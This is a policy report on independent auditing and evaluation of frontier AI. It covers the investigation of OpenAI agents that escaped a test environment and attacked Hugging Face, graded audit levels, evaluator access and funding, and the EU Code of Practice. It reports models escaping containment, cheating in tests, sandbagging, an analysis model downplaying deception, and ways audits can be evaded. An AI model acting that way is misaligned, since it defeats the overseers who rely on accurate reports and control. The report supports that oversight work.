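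Wijk and colleagues were most worried about their own analysis. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The analysis ran to more than a thousand pages and contained mistakes that took them some time to catch. The model also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and so played down deceptive behaviour. They found no sign that it had lied to them, but were not confident that they would have noticed. *OpenAI’s Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports their warning that relying on the model could weaken the findings.

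A model from another developer would have had less connection to the incident, though OpenAI might have been reluctant to send it confidential transcripts. More time would also have helped. The investigators thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the analysis agents' errors, but that the same work would have been impossible without AI in the time available.

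### The comparison with air accidents

Ottenheimer mocks METR as a Boeing lobbyist wearing the badge of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates air accidents. Ottenheimer objects that OpenAI supplied the premises, the data, the computing credits and the model used for analysis, and could edit what the investigators published. Policymakers got "a claim and no artifact to replay", Ottenheimer writes.

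The NTSB also depends on the companies it investigates, so the comparison is unfair in one respect. Manufacturers' engineers help it collect the facts because they know the aircraft best. But the board can compel companies to hand over evidence, it looks for the cause of the accident, and manufacturers have no right to edit its conclusions. METR and Redwood had none of these advantages, and they did not claim to have found the root cause.

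Investigators' lack of legal power affects what they write as well as what they see. Wijk and colleagues say they knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. Air-accident investigators don't have this concern because they don't need an airline's permission to investigate.

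The OpenAI investigation also did not settle the terms for later work. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, that Anthropic had the right to veto the review entirely or redact any part of it. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR expects different terms in future. But if a company vetoes a review under such terms, readers don't learn that it had the right to do so, because the disclosure is in the review itself.

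### A standard for investigating a failure

In July, before it began work at OpenAI, METR had already set out what a full investigation would need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes its proposal that developers keep systematic records of incidents in which agents act against their users' or developers' intentions, and that independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the most serious ones. METR had documented 44 such incidents across four companies by May, so choosing the most serious would matter.

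The investigation at OpenAI met only part of METR's list:

| What METR asked for | What the investigators had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts or test environments | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
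| Searches of the training data for similar behaviour | Outside the agreed scope |
| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data | Outside the agreed scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises |

METR accepts that a quicker, narrower investigation can help establish basic facts. But a longer one is still needed afterwards, because an account of what the agents did can't show whether training had rewarded similar behaviour or whether the developer's remedies will prevent it happening again.

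A reasonable standard would start with METR's list and add conditions that limit the developer's control over the investigation. The developer should preserve the models and records as soon as it discovers an incident. The investigators should set the period and the questions, including questions about missed warnings and the developer's response. Redactions should protect security and genuine trade secrets, and someone other than the developer should settle disputes about them. Investigators should also publish the limits of their access. One proposal for auditing AI companies uses such limits to define formal grades of assurance.

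Employees need protection too, because investigators learn little from interviews if staff are afraid to speak. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) describes a dispute over the dismissal of three employees who had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. Whatever the reasons for the dismissals, other employees may now be more cautious with an outside investigator.

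UK AISI said it intended to have METR review the institute's own incident. That would be better than leaving the institute to judge itself, but METR also works with UK AISI, and few other organisations have the necessary expertise. A public body with legal powers could reduce this dependence on a few evaluators. For now, governments rely on what the evaluators have been able to learn. On 30 September, METR's president testified to a US Senate subcommittee about the attack on Hugging Face (Painter, 2026). METR's inside knowledge of that attack came largely from the records and staff that OpenAI had chosen to make available.

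## A proposal for graded audits of AI companies

METR and Redwood published the limits of their investigation at OpenAI, so readers could judge how far to trust it. Few outside evaluations list their limits, and without such a list a reader can't tell whether the evaluators spent three weeks testing through a public interface or a year inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed grading every audit of an AI company by how much the auditor checked and how much it took on trust.

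Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy adviser, founded the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) to promote such audits. AVERI had raised $7.5 million of a planned $13 million and did not intend to sell audits itself, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). But some of the paper's 48 authors work at organisations that could sell audits, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so the proposal would create demand for those organisations' services.

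In the proposed audits, an auditor would use confidential information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to judge its systems and practices against outside standards. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour by models, theft and tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots.

### The four assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues call their grades AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. The costs and dates below are their own rough estimates from January 2026.

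| | AAL-1 (limited) | AAL-2 (moderate) | AAL-3 (high) | AAL-4 (very high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Months at least | Several years | Continuous |
| Access | Queries to several versions of a model, with filters on or off, and a few internal documents | Some of the model's internals, samples of logs, records of decisions, staff interviews | Every model, system, decision and relevant employee | The same, plus tamper-evident records and surprise inspections |
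| Taken on trust | Most of what the company states | That the sampled areas are typical and the company isn't deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That nobody has an entirely new way to evade the checks |
| Cost | $300,000 to $600,000 | $1 million or more | Several million dollars a year | Several million dollars a year |
| Feasible | Already | Early to mid-2026 | Possibly early 2027 | Possibly late 2027 |

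At AAL-1, a small team runs its own tests on one system, reads what the company gives it and interviews a few key people. The team might conclude that in three weeks it found no evidence that the system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. It would notice an obvious gap in a policy, but not that staff were ignoring a sound one. No audit had gone beyond this level by January, and the paper counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first examples.

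AAL-2 auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They repeat a sample of the company's own evaluations, ask staff how decisions are really made, and check that the model they test is the one customers use. They could then report that the company's results were reproducible and that it had followed its own release procedure. These checks should expose carelessness and cherry-picked results, though a company set on fraud could keep a system out of the sample. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the leading ones.

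At AAL-3, the auditors have access to everything. They stay for years, watch training runs and releases as they happen, and track how the company uses its computing power, so that a large secret training run would show up as missing capacity. They could state that they had not missed any run above an agreed size. An oversight body reads the unredacted report, and someone other than the company pays for the audit.

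AAL-4 is for readers who think the company would exploit any remaining gap. Several independently chosen teams assume that somebody is trying to deceive them. They use chips that can prove what software they are running, destroy hardware samples to check for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. The teams could confirm that a company was obeying agreed restrictions even if it had tried to evade them. Brundage and colleagues have in mind agreements between rival states, such as the United States and China.

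In January they judged AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. The main obstacle is showing that the company has left nothing out, since an auditor can only check the documents it has. A small omission can matter a great deal, because a model's weights can be carried out of a data centre on a USB stick. Researchers are still developing "proof of training", which would tie a finished model to a record of the computation that produced it. The upper levels also need automatic monitoring that detects changes without leaking secrets. The estimated dates assumed that large investments would begin soon, so they are closer to targets than forecasts.

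### One claim at each level

Suppose a company claims that its model's weights are protected against theft. The auditor must first ask which thieves the company has in mind, since controls that stop a criminal gang may not stop a foreign intelligence service. Suppose the company means a well-funded gang, and it keeps copies of the weights on 40 systems, one of them poorly secured.

Sending questions to the model, the main technical method at AAL-1, reveals almost nothing about where the company stores the weights. The auditor can read the security policy, interview the head of security and obtain a signed statement, but it can conclude at most that the company's account has no obvious gaps.

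At AAL-2, the auditor has specialists try to break into the systems and compares access logs with the company's policy. If one of 40 systems is faulty and the auditor examines ten at random, the sample has a 25% chance of including it. A clean result is evidence that the controls on those ten systems worked during the audit. Extending that conclusion to the other 30 requires assuming that they are similar.

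An AAL-3 auditor can examine all 40 and receive an alert whenever somebody copies the weights, so it should find the badly secured system. It can't rule out a 41st copy that never appeared in the inventory, made by someone who also tampered with the monitoring. AAL-4 is meant to find that copy through tamper-evident records, surprise inspections and rewards for informants. Even then, the auditor couldn't promise that no thief will ever succeed, because the gang may know of a software flaw that nobody else has found.

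### Why audit the company as well as the model

Testing the model could not have settled the claim about its weights, because that claim depends on the company's storage and procedures. Brundage and colleagues call this kind of mistake an abstraction error, in which the auditor draws a wrong conclusion about the company from a correct finding about the part it examined.

They describe several ways an audit can miss risks. An auditor may examine the flagship product while a riskier version runs inside the company. The July attack on Hugging Face, for example, involved an unreleased research model that an audit of OpenAI's public products would not have covered. An auditor may also test a set-up that the company later changes, perhaps by loosening a filter or adding a tool. Safe parts can combine into an unsafe system, as when a model refuses a harmful request in conversation but carries it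 out as an agent once the request is split into innocent-looking steps. A company can also guard its public interface well but leave its training systems exposed.

Deception is another reason to look beyond the model. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026), in an interview for the legal publication Lawfare, discussed the "Volkswagen problem", named after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Auditors are unlikely to catch such deception from test results alone, but have a better chance if they can also inspect the system in ordinary use.

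A harder question is what standard to audit a whole company against. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that existing laws contain few substantive safety standards, so the main standard may be the company's own framework. Rigorous audits could then give a vague framework undeserved credibility, unless auditors also say plainly that it is weak. The proposal lets auditors do this by having them judge companies against industry best practice as well.

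### When a result expires

A three-month audit of GPT-6 Astra that began when OpenAI released it in September would have ended after its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had appeared.

Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model. If one of these changed materially, the certificate would lapse or drop to a lower grade until an auditor had reviewed the change. Slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture would get a thorough review once or twice a year. A release, a large training run or a serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor the deployed system.

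Nobody has agreed on what counts as a material change. Financial auditors have thresholds for this, but AI companies adjust their systems constantly, and a small adjustment can have large effects. If every change counted, no certificate would stay valid for long, but if few did, a system could become very different from the one audited through changes that were each too small to report.

### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

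The reliability of a grade depends on the auditor who awards it. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with a basic qualification in AI systems, auditing methods and ethics, and additional qualifications in specialties such as biosecurity or information security. Firms could also earn accreditation, and governments could require it when buying AI services. People without accreditation could still do technical work on an audit, which matters because experts are scarce. The paper suggests training academics, who already have many of the skills and may welcome the income.

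A nonprofit would oversee the auditors. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States set up after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron. The nonprofit would write standards, inspect audits, fine bad auditors and withdraw their accreditation. It could inspect an audit by giving a second auditor the same access and checking whether both reach the same conclusion. A government would approve the standards, but the nonprofit could pay its staff more than a government does, which it would have to do to recruit from a rich industry. To stop any one country or company from controlling it, several governments could appoint board members, many of them from outside the AI and auditing industries.

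Commercial auditors also see the need. In *Schellman CEO*, an opinion article about the White House's agreement with AI companies, Desai (2026) asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells accredited AI assurance, so it would gain from a rule that favoured accredited firms. Financial auditing is also an imperfect precedent. Brundage and colleagues note that auditors of company accounts still struggle with conflicts of interest and box-ticking after the reforms, and that the public expects an audit to rule out fraud when auditors promise much less.

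A different criticism comes from *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment*, which faults *Frontier AI Auditing* and other papers for treating the production of evidence and the judgement of it as one activity. Attacking a company's network to test it takes different skills from weighing up the whole case for safety, and the essay sees little benefit in having the same organisation employ people for both. It also expects companies to produce most of the relevant facts. *Frontier AI Auditing* partly anticipates the objection by proposing a lead auditor who hires specialists and is responsible for the overall conclusion. But if most of the facts do come from the company, the lead auditor's main task is to decide which ones to believe, and a qualification in running tests is poor preparation for that.

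### Secrets on both sides

Letting an auditor inspect every copy of a model's weights adds one more person who could leak them. In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Developers also worry about spies and about competitors learning how they train their models.

Evaluators also have confidential material, such as biology answer keys that contain dangerous information and test questions that would become less useful if a developer trained its next model on them, even by accident. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's material without consent. They also want AI auditors, like financial auditors, to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without good reason.

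Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) include the Meta leak among their examples in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a report for the British defence think tank RUSI, supported by Google. They distinguish three levels of access. With black-box access, an evaluator asks questions and sees the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word, or permission to train the model further. White-box access covers the weights, the training data and the design documents.

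They then rate how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. This is part of their matrix:

| What the evaluator can do or see | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past safeguards | Accidental exposure | Access that outlasts its purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask questions | Medium | – | High | Low | Medium |
| Read the internals | High | – | Medium | High | – |
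| Change the internals | Medium | High | High | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | Medium | Low | High | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Low | Medium | High | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

"High" means the attack or leak would be much harder without this access, and a dash means the matrix has no rating. Permission to change a model's internals carries the most risk overall. Asking the model questions is also risky, because someone who collects enough answers can train an imitation of the model on them. The high rating for accidental exposure of evaluation data is consistent with the bug in METR's transcript viewer.

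Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative, and they rest largely on expert judgement. The matrix also shows only what a developer risks by granting access, not what an evaluator would miss without it, so a cautious company could use it to justify refusing almost any request. The accompanying list of controls is more useful for reaching agreement because it lets the two parties negotiate the conditions of access as well as whether to grant it. The controls include passwords that expire automatically, monitoring for unusual activity, a security check on the evaluator before access begins, and a checklist for ending access.

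### Testing without showing the questions or the model

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a chip that even the machine's owner can't look into, could protect both the developer and the evaluator. They first agree on a testing program, and the chip proves to both of them that it is running exactly that program. The developer then sends the encrypted weights, and the evaluator sends the encrypted questions. The chip decrypts them only inside the enclave and releases only the result that the parties agreed on. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and UK AISI have tried this using software called PySyft, though only on small models that were not in commercial use.

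Evaluators catch cheating, refusals and broken tasks largely by reading transcripts, which they cannot do if the enclave releases only a score. If it releases the transcripts, the developer can work out the questions. The parties could let only the evaluator read the transcripts, but then the developer has to trust the evaluator with whatever the model reveals, including any dangerous answers.

Zero-knowledge proofs, a technique from cryptography, let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing anything else. The company first publishes a tamper-evident digital fingerprint of the model. Later proofs refer to that fingerprint, so the company can't substitute another model without being detected. The method is still too slow for frontier models. It also works only for questions that someone has thought of in advance, while much of an auditor's value comes from noticing things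 nobody asked about.

For the next few years, auditors will probably have to rely on older methods. They can work on the company's premises on monitored computers, or divide the secrets so that no one person sees them all. Companies considering a merger already do something similar with "clean teams", whose members may see a rival's confidential data but take no part in decisions where it would give an unfair advantage.

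### Who pays the auditor

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, traces 519 evaluations in 75 system cards to the organisations that ran and funded them. Developers ran 68% of them internally, and outsiders ran about 166, or roughly two per system card. The same few evaluators appear repeatedly, and some receive money from developers whose models they help to evaluate. Funding comes from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and is more concentrated than chance would explain. The paper covers only what companies and funders disclose, and its count gives a quick automated test the same weight as a month of expert work. Its findings are still good evidence that outside testing is limited and has few funders.

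Enron's collapse is the standard warning about auditors who depend on their clients. Brundage and colleagues say that an auditor's fee should never depend on its findings, but they don't consider this sufficient, because the auditor may still hope that the company will hire it again. Guidelines in other industries treat an auditor's independence as under threat when one client supplies more than 10% or 15% of its fees. AI auditors would find it hard to stay under these limits. An auditor whose only clients were six equally large developers would get about 17% of its income from each. It would need more than ten such clients to stay under 10%, and there aren't that many leading companies at the frontier, so either the limit has to be higher or auditors need other business.

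Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that developers pay into a common fund that pays evaluators. Evaluators would then depend less on pleasing any one company to earn their next fee. The companies would still share an interest in lenient auditors, so someone other than the companies would have to run the fund. The fund also would not solve the problem of access. METR took no money for its work at OpenAI, but it still needed OpenAI to give it access.

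Philanthropic money creates a different kind of conflict. In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, written when OpenAI's o1 was new, Leicht points out that the same donors often fund both evaluators and the policy groups that want governments to require evaluations. Opponents of regulation can easily present this as a lobby creating work for itself. The authorship of *Frontier AI Auditing* is open to the same attack.

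Leicht also complains that evaluators have an incentive to study whatever will produce alarming results, because those attract attention. A model that misbehaves in 1% of tests makes almost as good a headline as one that misbehaves in 50%. Developers can benefit too, since a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. If companies then release the models anyway and nothing terrible happens, people learn to ignore the warnings. Enron's auditor had the opposite bias, because it had reason to find too little. A company-funded auditor may be too lenient and an attention-seeking evaluator too alarming, and averaging their findings would not produce a reliable answer.

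Leicht would turn evaluators into ordinary businesses without a political mission, which governments and civil society groups would hire. This depends on governments or charities having the money, and until they do, a for-profit evaluator's obvious customers are the developers. Leicht would also attach a clear recommendation to each set of results, from "don't release" to "release without limits". This would improve the AAL scheme, because its grades indicate how sure the auditor is but not what anyone should do.

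### What companies have agreed to since

The industry's earlier position was more guarded than the auditing proposal. In its report on third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum says they can complement a company's own safety work "in appropriate contexts". It values them for confirming a developer's claims and for adding methods and expertise. The Forum and Brundage's group disagree mainly over who decides which contexts are appropriate. If the developer decides, it can invite outsiders to check only its strongest work.

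In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to host outside evaluators with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman made the same pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry body to test advanced models before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed such a body in July, modelled on the one through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves.

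Evaluators replied with the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which more than 100 people signed and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton backed, as The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reported. The signatories want evaluators to have full editorial control and no other significant business with the company. They also want each company to admit several organisations and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff. Publishing disagreements is valuable because a single agreed report can hide its authors' uncertainty.

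Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the problem of turning access into useful results. An evaluator with employee-like access, for example, would see a lot, but most employees couldn't certify that their company has no secret training run or unlisted copy of the weights. To establish that, an evaluator needs a precise claim to test, a way to tell whether the records are complete, and enough time. In the AAL scheme, access likewise matters little unless it reduces what the auditor has to take on trust.

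At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a joint commitment with the White House that includes independent audits. Duball describes the arrangement as self-regulation in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Some laws are stricter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites the European rules on external evaluators and Illinois' SB 315, which requires large developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's section on safety frameworks. The paper also notes that most outside evaluators have never had access to a developer's live internal systems, although on-site inspection is common in industries such as nuclear power.

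Anthropic was the first company to act. In October it began giving a METR team employee-like access, and METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. It is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Consultancies often earn money by helping clients adopt AI, so Accenture's role may test the rule against other significant business.

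OpenAI signed agreements with its four embedded assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees with the other critics that the terms fall short of Altman's pledge, but praises OpenAI for its choice of partners and for acting voluntarily. OpenAI says the agreements fulfil its White House commitments, which is plausible because those commitments require less than the pledge.

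On 6 December, Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies had agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, with dates in January for control standards and board reviews. A hiring deadline doesn't settle what the auditors may see or publish. The companies would also still hire their own auditors, an arrangement that Brundage and colleagues had wanted the field to start replacing by the end of 2026.

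## The European Union's code of practice: evaluation as a legal duty

The audits that American developers promised the White House are voluntary. In the European Union, developers of the most capable models have had a legal duty to evaluate them since August 2025. Since August 2026 the AI Office, part of the European Commission, has been able to penalise developers that fail to evaluate these models.

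### From the AI Act to the Code

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning large-scale risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. The law presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's summary, the developer must notify the Commission of the model, evaluate it, limit the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity.

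The Act does not specify what a good evaluation involves. For guidance, developers can turn to the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) links each main commitment to the articles of the Act behind it. The commitment to analyse risks requires state-of-the-art model evaluations, and Appendix 3 sets the rules for them.

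Signatories must consider at least four risks: large-scale hacking, loss of human control, mass manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. They may proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after leaving a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that evaluators failed to draw out everything the model can do.

Signing is voluntary, and following the Code is not conclusive proof of compliance. A developer that doesn't sign has the same duties under the Act and must show another way that it meets them. In August 2026 the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

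### What Appendix 3 requires

The Code's full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A glossary suggests ways to show this, such as large enough samples, repeated runs under varied conditions, close reading of transcripts, and a record of how the test differs from the real world. The Code sets no minimum number of runs or tasks.

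The rules on elicitation are firmer. Developers must elicit the model's capabilities at least as skilfully as the attackers in their own risk scenarios would, and test it with tools like those it will have when in use. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging. Several of the company frameworks that SaferAI scored contained nothing about matching real attackers.

Evaluation teams, inside or outside the company, need both technical skill and knowledge of the risk. A doctorate, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years' relevant work can each count as evidence. The developer must give these teams adequate computing power, engineering help and access, including to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards where appropriate. It must also give them enough time, and the Code lists "at least 20 business days" as suitable for most risks and methods. Four weeks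 would be long enough for the UK AI Security Institute's standard tier of tests, and perhaps for its deep tier.

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) objects that the Code calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that means. The appendix does name several kinds of access, such as access to a model's written reasoning and internal activations, but a developer can still argue that a particular evaluation doesn't need them.

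The Act requires evaluation, and the Code adds that a signatory must have independent outsiders evaluate the model as well as doing its own tests. An evaluator counts as independent if it doesn't depend on the developer financially, operationally or through its management, and reaches its conclusions free of the developer's control. It is doubtful whether METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify, since OpenAI had the right to block conclusions that rested on non-public information. But the Code also protects commercial secrets, so the AI Office would have to decide how much control a developer can have over a report before the evaluator no longer counts as independent.

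Outside testing continues after release. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with few safeguards. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow some basic rules, and can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. To get this access, evaluators must apply and meet the developer's published criteria.

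### When a developer can do without an outsider

The Code has two exceptions. The first covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the full process. Suppose a developer trains three models and has outsiders evaluate the largest. The scores below are invented:

| | General ability | Hacking | Biology | Outside evaluation needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large model | 80% | 60% | 55% | Yes |
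| Medium model | 74% | 52% | 50% | No |
| Small coding model | 70% | 66% | 40% | For hacking only |

The medium model scores no higher than the large one on anything, so the developer may skip the outside evaluation if it has also found no materially different way for the model to cause harm and no other reason to think the risk is higher. The exception might no longer apply if the developer gave the medium model weaker filters. The developer compares the models separately for each risk, so the coding model needs outside evaluators for hacking but not for biology.

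*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the same kind of example: once Anthropic has shown that its Opus model is safe, it has little left to do for Sonnet and Haiku if they have similar protections.

This is a sensible way to save effort, but its weakness is that the comparison model can also be one the developer released before the Code existed, provided there is no good reason to think its risks are unacceptable. OpenAI's o3, which has expert-level virology scores, is old enough. OpenAI could therefore try to exempt a new model by comparing it with o3, which never went through the Code's process.

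The second exception applies when a developer can't find a qualified evaluator. Suppose a developer wants an outside test for mass manipulation. It advertises for 20 business days and contacts the evaluators it knows of, but only two groups reply, one that has never tested a model and one that has no secure computers. The developer may then rely on its own tests alone. But it must treat the missing outside test as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and explain to the AI Office why it used no outside evaluator.

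The Code requires an early search, so a developer shouldn't be able to use this exception just because it started late. A call of 20 business days followed by 20 business days of testing takes eight weeks. But the developer makes the initial judgement about who is qualified, and one that wanted to avoid scrutiny could set strict criteria.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office should have an unredacted Model Report by the time a model goes on sale, although it can allow a short delay. The report contains the evaluation results and the reasons for thinking the risks acceptable. The public may get only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

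The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant evaluation, such as transcripts of runs. So few samples can easily miss misbehaviour. If a model tried to cheat in 14% of runs, as GPT-5.4 did in the British institute's hacking tests, five transcripts would have a 53% chance of including an example (1 − 0.86^5). At a cheating rate of 1%, the chance would be 5%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it first has to suspect that it needs them.

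Its legal powers come from four articles of the Act:

| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Require documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so |
| 93 | Require safeguards, or have the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Impose fines |

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm publication WSGR Data Advisor (2026). For a company with €30 billion in turnover, the maximum would be €900 million. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* notes that a developer also risks a fine for incomplete or misleading answers.

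The power to appoint experts matters most for third-party evaluation. An evaluator working for the AI Office would not need the developer's invitation, unlike METR and Redwood when they investigated the attack on Hugging Face.

None of these powers applied during the first year, when the AI Office held "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still its first choice. A later set of amendments, the AI Omnibus, kept 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement for general-purpose models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese outlet Yicai, reports that the amendments postponed rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, and banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

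### The first months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their duties. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received requests.

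On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", according to KIberblick's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026). In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's hacking incidents. The requests covered security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office had found that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient. Requests for information are the mildest of the AI Office's formal powers, and public reports up to early December describe no stronger action.

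It is unclear how far the Act applies in these cases. According to New York Times reporting summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026), OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face after escaping a restricted test environment, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release. Signatories of the Code promise to assess risks throughout development, but the routine checks can be light, automated ones that need not meet Appendix 3. The full process is normally required only before release. A developer could therefore follow the Code's evaluation rules and still have an unreleased model that no outsider has tested.

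Staffing is another constraint. The unit that evaluates models had 36 people in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and the AI safety unit had about 40 in October, according to Uuk's newsletter. The experts who chaired the drafting of the chapter had called for 100. They also urged the Commission to copy the British institute, which recruits from the leading developers by hiring quickly and paying unusually well for a government body.

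### Who keeps the standard up to date

While the Code was in preparation, *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024) proposed four qualities of a good evaluation. Appendix 3 now includes three of them but omits portability. An evaluation is portable if another organisation can run it on its own machines without rebuilding it. Omitting portability is unfortunate, because the AI Office will struggle to check developers' results with 40 people if it first has to reconstruct each test.

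Paskov and colleagues also warned that a fixed standard could do harm. Contamination makes benchmarks less reliable over time, and models can gain new abilities suddenly. Developers might then keep running an approved test after it had stopped measuring anything useful.

They therefore proposed a task force of vetted independent researchers within the bodies that the Act created. It would publish updated standards regularly, perhaps every twelve months, with extra updates for urgent issues. It would also approve outside evaluators, review them periodically, and audit evaluations conducted by developers, outsiders and the AI Office.

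The Code deals with change differently. It requires methods that are "at least state-of-the-art", so the standard can rise without a change to the text, but someone has to decide which methods qualify. If nobody independent does, each developer will argue that its own methods do. The chairs suggested reviewing the chapter about every two years. At the pace METR estimated in January, models' time horizons would double eight times between reviews.

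The companies that signed the Code set up a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to make application of the Code consistent. The taskforce is not the independent body that Paskov and colleagues had in mind.

Any such standard could become a box-ticking exercise. A developer could hire people with doctorates, give them 20 days and submit five transcripts per test, yet still run an evaluation that measures the wrong thing. Paskov and colleagues acknowledge that standards can create a false sense of security, and that it will be hard to tell whether they work. The Code limits this danger by requiring validity instead of a fixed procedure. But validity is a matter of judgement, so the AI Office will find it harder to prove a breach. A task force that examined actual evaluations would help with that more than one that only wrote rules.

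The shortage of evaluators is the more serious problem. The chairs assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, but cited estimates that hundreds of models could exceed the Act's computing threshold within a few years. If 100 models a year needed outside tests for all four risks, and each test took one team 20 business days, the work would occupy about 36 teams full-time (8,000 team-days). Ten models would need about four teams. Meeting the demand for tests would therefore be hard without both the exception for similarly safe models and a threshold that rises as the most advanced models use more computing power.

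Approving evaluators could make the shortage worse. Paskov and colleagues fear that extra procedures would discourage newcomers. Under the Code, a shortage also weakens the duty, because developers can more often say that they found no qualified evaluator.

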